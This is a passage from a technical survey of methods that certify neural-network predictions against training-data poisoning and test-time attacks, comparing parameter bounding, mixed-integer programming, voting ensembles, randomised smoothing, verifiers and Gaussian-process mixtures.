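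Two further simplifications loosen the bounds. For each parameter, the method assumes that the attacker poisons the $n$ data points that would move that parameter furthest, although a real attacker has to choose one set of points for all parameters. It also allows $n$ new poisoned points in every batch. One experiment on household electricity use has about 205 batches, so a budget of 100 points per batch allows for about 20,500 poisoned points. The certificate for the whole dataset still covers only 100 poisoned points, because they might all fall in the same batch.

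Useful guarantees therefore tend to require large batches and short training. In the 2024 experiment on handwritten digits, each batch was the entire training set of 60,000 images, so three epochs of training took three gradient steps. The largest model was PilotNet, a convolutional network that predicts steering angles from images with 39,600 values each. Sosnin and colleagues trained only its dense layers on possibly poisoned data, for two epochs.

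A more substantial guarantee came from fine-tuning the dense layer of a small convolutional network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, including scans of a disease that pre-training had left out. With batches of 6,000, the certified accuracy stayed above the pre-trained model's accuracy until the attacker could flip about 600 labels per batch. So fine-tuning was worthwhile even in the worst case, as long as fewer labels than that were wrong.

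The extra computation reportedly makes a training step take less than twice as long in typical cases. A step took 53 seconds instead of 42 for PilotNet, but 0.96 seconds instead of 0.10 for the retinal scans. Problems with many classes are harder because interval bounds on the cross-entropy loss are especially loose. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that these bounds can become vacuous within a few training steps.

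In the electricity experiments, both wider and deeper networks had looser guarantees. The finite-width error of kernel certificates, by contrast, shrinks as the network widens. A network of moderate width may therefore be too narrow for a kernel certificate and too wide for a useful parameter enclosure.

The 2025 version of the method can compute tighter enclosures by replacing the intervals with polytopes, which record how parameters depend on one another, or with mixed-integer constraints. Both require more computation.

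### Exact certification of a training run

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) writes the attack, every training step and the final predictions as one optimisation problem, which avoids over-approximation. If the solver finishes, it finds the most damaging permitted attack and proves that none is worse. If it runs out of time, its best upper bound on the damage is still a valid certificate, though not an exact one.

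This problem is harder than verifying a trained network. A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, and both are unknown here because poisoned data changes the weights. The program therefore contains products of unknowns throughout. It also needs a separate binary variable for each ReLU unit, data point and training step, to record whether the unit is on. With 128 hidden units, 16 training steps and batches of 20 points, this makes 40,960 binary variables. LabelCert needs only three per labelled training point, regardless of the network's width or the length of training.

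The formulation covers ReLU networks, but every experiment used a single linear layer. Sosnin and colleagues gave the solver an hour and eight processor threads per problem.

| Dataset | Task | Training points | Input features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | two flower species | 80 | 4 |
| Diabetes | disease progression | 320 | 10 |
| Halfmoons | two interlocking curves | 100 | 9, after expansion |

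On Iris, the model trained for four epochs with batches of 20, or 16 steps in total. On Halfmoons, the solver proved its answer optimal for up to five label flips. For six or more flips, it ran out of time and returned only a bound.

The exact results also show how loose the relaxations are. In all these settings, the existing incomplete methods certified 0% of test predictions. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets. With few training points, each poisoned point contributes a large share of the average gradient, so the enclosures widen quickly.

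For a linear classifier trained to convergence on a convex loss, the optimality conditions behind LabelCert and ScaLabelCert give an exact answer with less computation because they don't depend on the training path. ScaLabelCert works on 50,000 images, while the mixed-integer program is difficult to solve for 100 points. Encoding every training step is worthwhile when training stops early or the loss is not convex in the parameters, as in a network with a hidden layer. The experiments cover short training runs but not hidden layers.

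### Voting ensembles and smoothed classifiers

Partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced, avoids analysing training at all. For label flips, the trainer sorts the data without using the labels and splits it into $k$ portions, and one member of the ensemble learns from each. Since every label belongs to one portion, a flip can change at most one vote. If the winning class has $N_1$ votes, the runner-up has $N_2$, and ties go to the winner, the prediction survives

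$$\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

flips. The members can have any width and use any training method, as long as training is deterministic. Otherwise, retraining could also change the votes of members whose data the attacker never touched.

This certificate cannot guarantee a prediction against more than $k/2$ flips. With 1,000 members on CIFAR-10 the limit is 500, and according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, Levine and Feizi certified no test image against more than that. Raising the limit requires more members, each with less data. One thousand members on CIFAR-10 have 50 labelled images each, and 3,000 members on MNIST have 20. Features learned without labels make it possible to train members on so few labelled images.

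Even so, in the 2024 comparison on MNIST, Abstract Gradient Training never achieved a higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of 3,000 models, but the two certificates cover different models.

Randomised smoothing uses noise instead of votes. For two classes, the trainer flips each label with probability $q$ before training, and the smoothed classifier predicts the class that wins most often over this noise. Let $p$ be the probability that the other class wins when the underlying labels are clean. The form of the certificate that Mohgaonkar and colleagues use guarantees the prediction against $r$ adversarial flips if

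$$r\,(1-2q)\,\ln\frac{1-q}{q}\;\le\;-\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big).$$

The left side measures how far $r$ flips can shift the distribution of noisy labels, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The right side is the shift that would raise the other class's probability from $p$ to one half, and neither side depends on the architecture.

Estimating $p$ for a neural network is difficult because it generally requires retraining on many noisy copies of the labels. If 1,000 retrained networks all give the same prediction, $p$ is below 0.0069 with 99.9% confidence. That bound certifies one flip at $q=0.1$ and five at $q=0.3$, where the networks train with 30% of the labels wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided retraining by using linear classifiers, for which they could bound $p$ with a formula. On MNIST, Abstract Gradient Training beat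 their method only for small numbers of flips.

### EnsembleCert

Mohgaonkar and colleagues' EnsembleCert combines the certificates of an ensemble's members, even when the members differ in robustness. Suppose four members vote for class A and one for class B, and changing the A votes takes 2, 3, 8 and 10 flips. An attacker has to change two of them to change the prediction. The standard certificate counts each changed vote as one flip, so it guarantees the prediction against one flip. Changing the two least robust votes actually takes $2+3=5$ flips, so EnsembleCert guarantees the prediction against four.

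With more than two classes, the attacker can also move votes to a third class, which reduces the leader's count without adding to the rival's. Finding the combination of moves that requires the smallest attack is a knapsack problem, in which one selects items by their weight and value. The time to solve it grows only as $K\,k^2$ for $K$ classes and $k$ members.

Most of the reported results use infinitely wide ensemble members, so they are subject to the same doubts about finite width. To show that the method also works for finite models, Mohgaonkar and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 with members certified by parameter bounding. For each member, they increased the number of flips one at a time until the certificate failed. This procedure can only underestimate the number of flips an attacker needs, so the proof remains valid. The ensemble's certified accuracy was substantially higher than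 under the standard certificate.

Both certificates in this experiment cover the same ensemble, so the improvement comes from a tighter proof rather than a more robust model. However, the "finite-width networks" are linear classifiers on frozen SimCLR features and have no hidden layer. The computation required for repeated certification also limited the experiment to a few ensemble members.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues' comparison of ScaLabelCert with parameter bounding, by contrast, involves two different models. Parameter bounding certifies a linear layer that was trained for only two epochs, with clipped gradients. Clipping limits the influence of any one data point, but it also changes the model that training produces. ScaLabelCert did better at every clipping level they tried. They acknowledge that the models differ but consider them similar enough for a meaningful comparison, and they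 attribute the gap to the exactness of their method. Looseness in the parameter bounds probably explains much of the gap, but the different training could also matter. To separate these effects, one could apply both methods to the same linear classifier, or run strong attacks on the trained layer to see how many of its uncertified predictions are vulnerable.

### Test-time attacks on a trained network

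When only the test input can change, the weights are fixed, so a practitioner can verify the trained network directly. A kernel certificate is therefore less useful here than it is against poisoning.

Incomplete verifiers such as CROWN enclose each activation function between two straight lines and trace the resulting bounds back to the input. For $m$ layers of $n$ units, the running time grows as $m^2n^3$, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Complete verifiers also split the problem according to whether uncertain ReLU units are on or off. Fifty uncertain units allow up to $2^{50}$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$, although good bounds can rule out most of them together. In their 2026 survey of this work, Sosnin and colleagues write that incomplete methods can handle large architectures but often give vacuous bounds.

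Researchers have tested verifiers on networks far larger than any in the poisoning experiments. The benchmarks of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition include VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, because a verifier may succeed on a very large network when the attacker can change only a few pixels and fail on a much smaller one when every pixel can change. Networks are also easier to verify when they are trained to be.

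Randomised smoothing scales to larger networks, but it certifies a classifier that averages over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in 2019 that such a classifier had 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against changes to the input of Euclidean length below 0.5. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the certifier estimates the average by sampling.

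For backdoor attacks, the altered test input alone can prevent certification. In the retinal-scan experiment, test-time changes of only 0.009 per pixel reduced certified accuracy below 50%, even without poisoning.

### Gaussian-process mixtures with a stated error

Another approach keeps the connection to infinite width but quantifies the approximation error. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024) approximates a finite network with random weights by a mixture of Gaussian processes. The weights may have different distributions, so the method can also describe an approximate Bayesian posterior after training.

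If the inputs to a layer are fixed and its weights are Gaussian, the layer's weighted sums are Gaussian. Adams and colleagues replace the random outputs of each layer with a finite set of representative values. Each value leads to one Gaussian for the next layer, and together these Gaussians form a mixture. Adams and colleagues bound the error of each replacement and carry the bound through the remaining layers. For any finite set of inputs, a finer set of values brings the mixture as close to the network's output distribution as desired.

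They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which pairs draws from the two distributions to make the typical difference between them as small as possible. If the version based on squared differences is at most $\epsilon$, paired outputs differ by $m$ or more with probability at most $\epsilon^2/m^2$. For example, suppose $\epsilon=0.02$ and the mixture's output exceeds 0.2 with probability 0.99. Paired outputs differ by 0.2 or more with probability at most 0.01, so the finite network's output is positive with probability at least $0.99-0.01=0.98$. A calculation like this is not possible with the $\ln w/\sqrt w$ rate, because its constant is unknown.

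However, the method does not make the kernel certificates valid for a finite trained network. It describes a distribution over networks, whereas gradient descent from a given initialisation produces one network with fixed weights. It also establishes closeness only at a finite set of inputs, but an attacker can choose from a continuum. Poisoned training data would change the weight distribution, so every permitted dataset would need its own mixture.

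### The cost of each route

The choice of poisoning certificate depends partly on which model one is willing to deploy. Partition aggregation and smoothing require replacing a single network with an ensemble or a smoothed classifier. Parameter bounding and mixed-integer programming certify an existing training procedure, except that parameter bounding requires gradient clipping when the attacker can insert arbitrary data.

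| Route | Object certified | Type of guarantee | Exact? | Largest reported scale | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel limit | infinitely wide network | deterministic in the limit | for label flips | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, on frozen features | finite network may deviate |
| Parameter bounding | one training run with a fixed seed | deterministic | no | dense layers of PilotNet | intervals widen at every step |
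| Mixed-integer program | one training run with a fixed seed | deterministic | if the solver finishes | linear models, up to 320 training points | solving time |
| Partition aggregation | voting ensemble | deterministic | no | 3,000 members on MNIST | little data per member |
| EnsembleCert, finite members | voting ensemble | deterministic | no | a few linear members on CIFAR-10 | cost and looseness of member certificates |
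| Label smoothing | classifier averaged over label noise | probabilistic if sampled | no | linear models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 | heavy noise or many retrainings |
| Test-time verifier | one trained network | deterministic | complete verifiers only | VGG-16 | loose bounds or long searches |
| Gaussian-process mixture | network with random weights | numerical bound on the error in distribution | no | finite sets of inputs | no cover for poisoning or a continuum of inputs |

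None of these results is an exact poisoning certificate for a finite network with a hidden ReLU layer. The mixed-integer program could in principle provide one, and solving a very small case would be especially useful for testing the kernel certificates. With the same data, loss and penalty, the solver could search for a poisoned dataset that changes a prediction the kernel method had certified.
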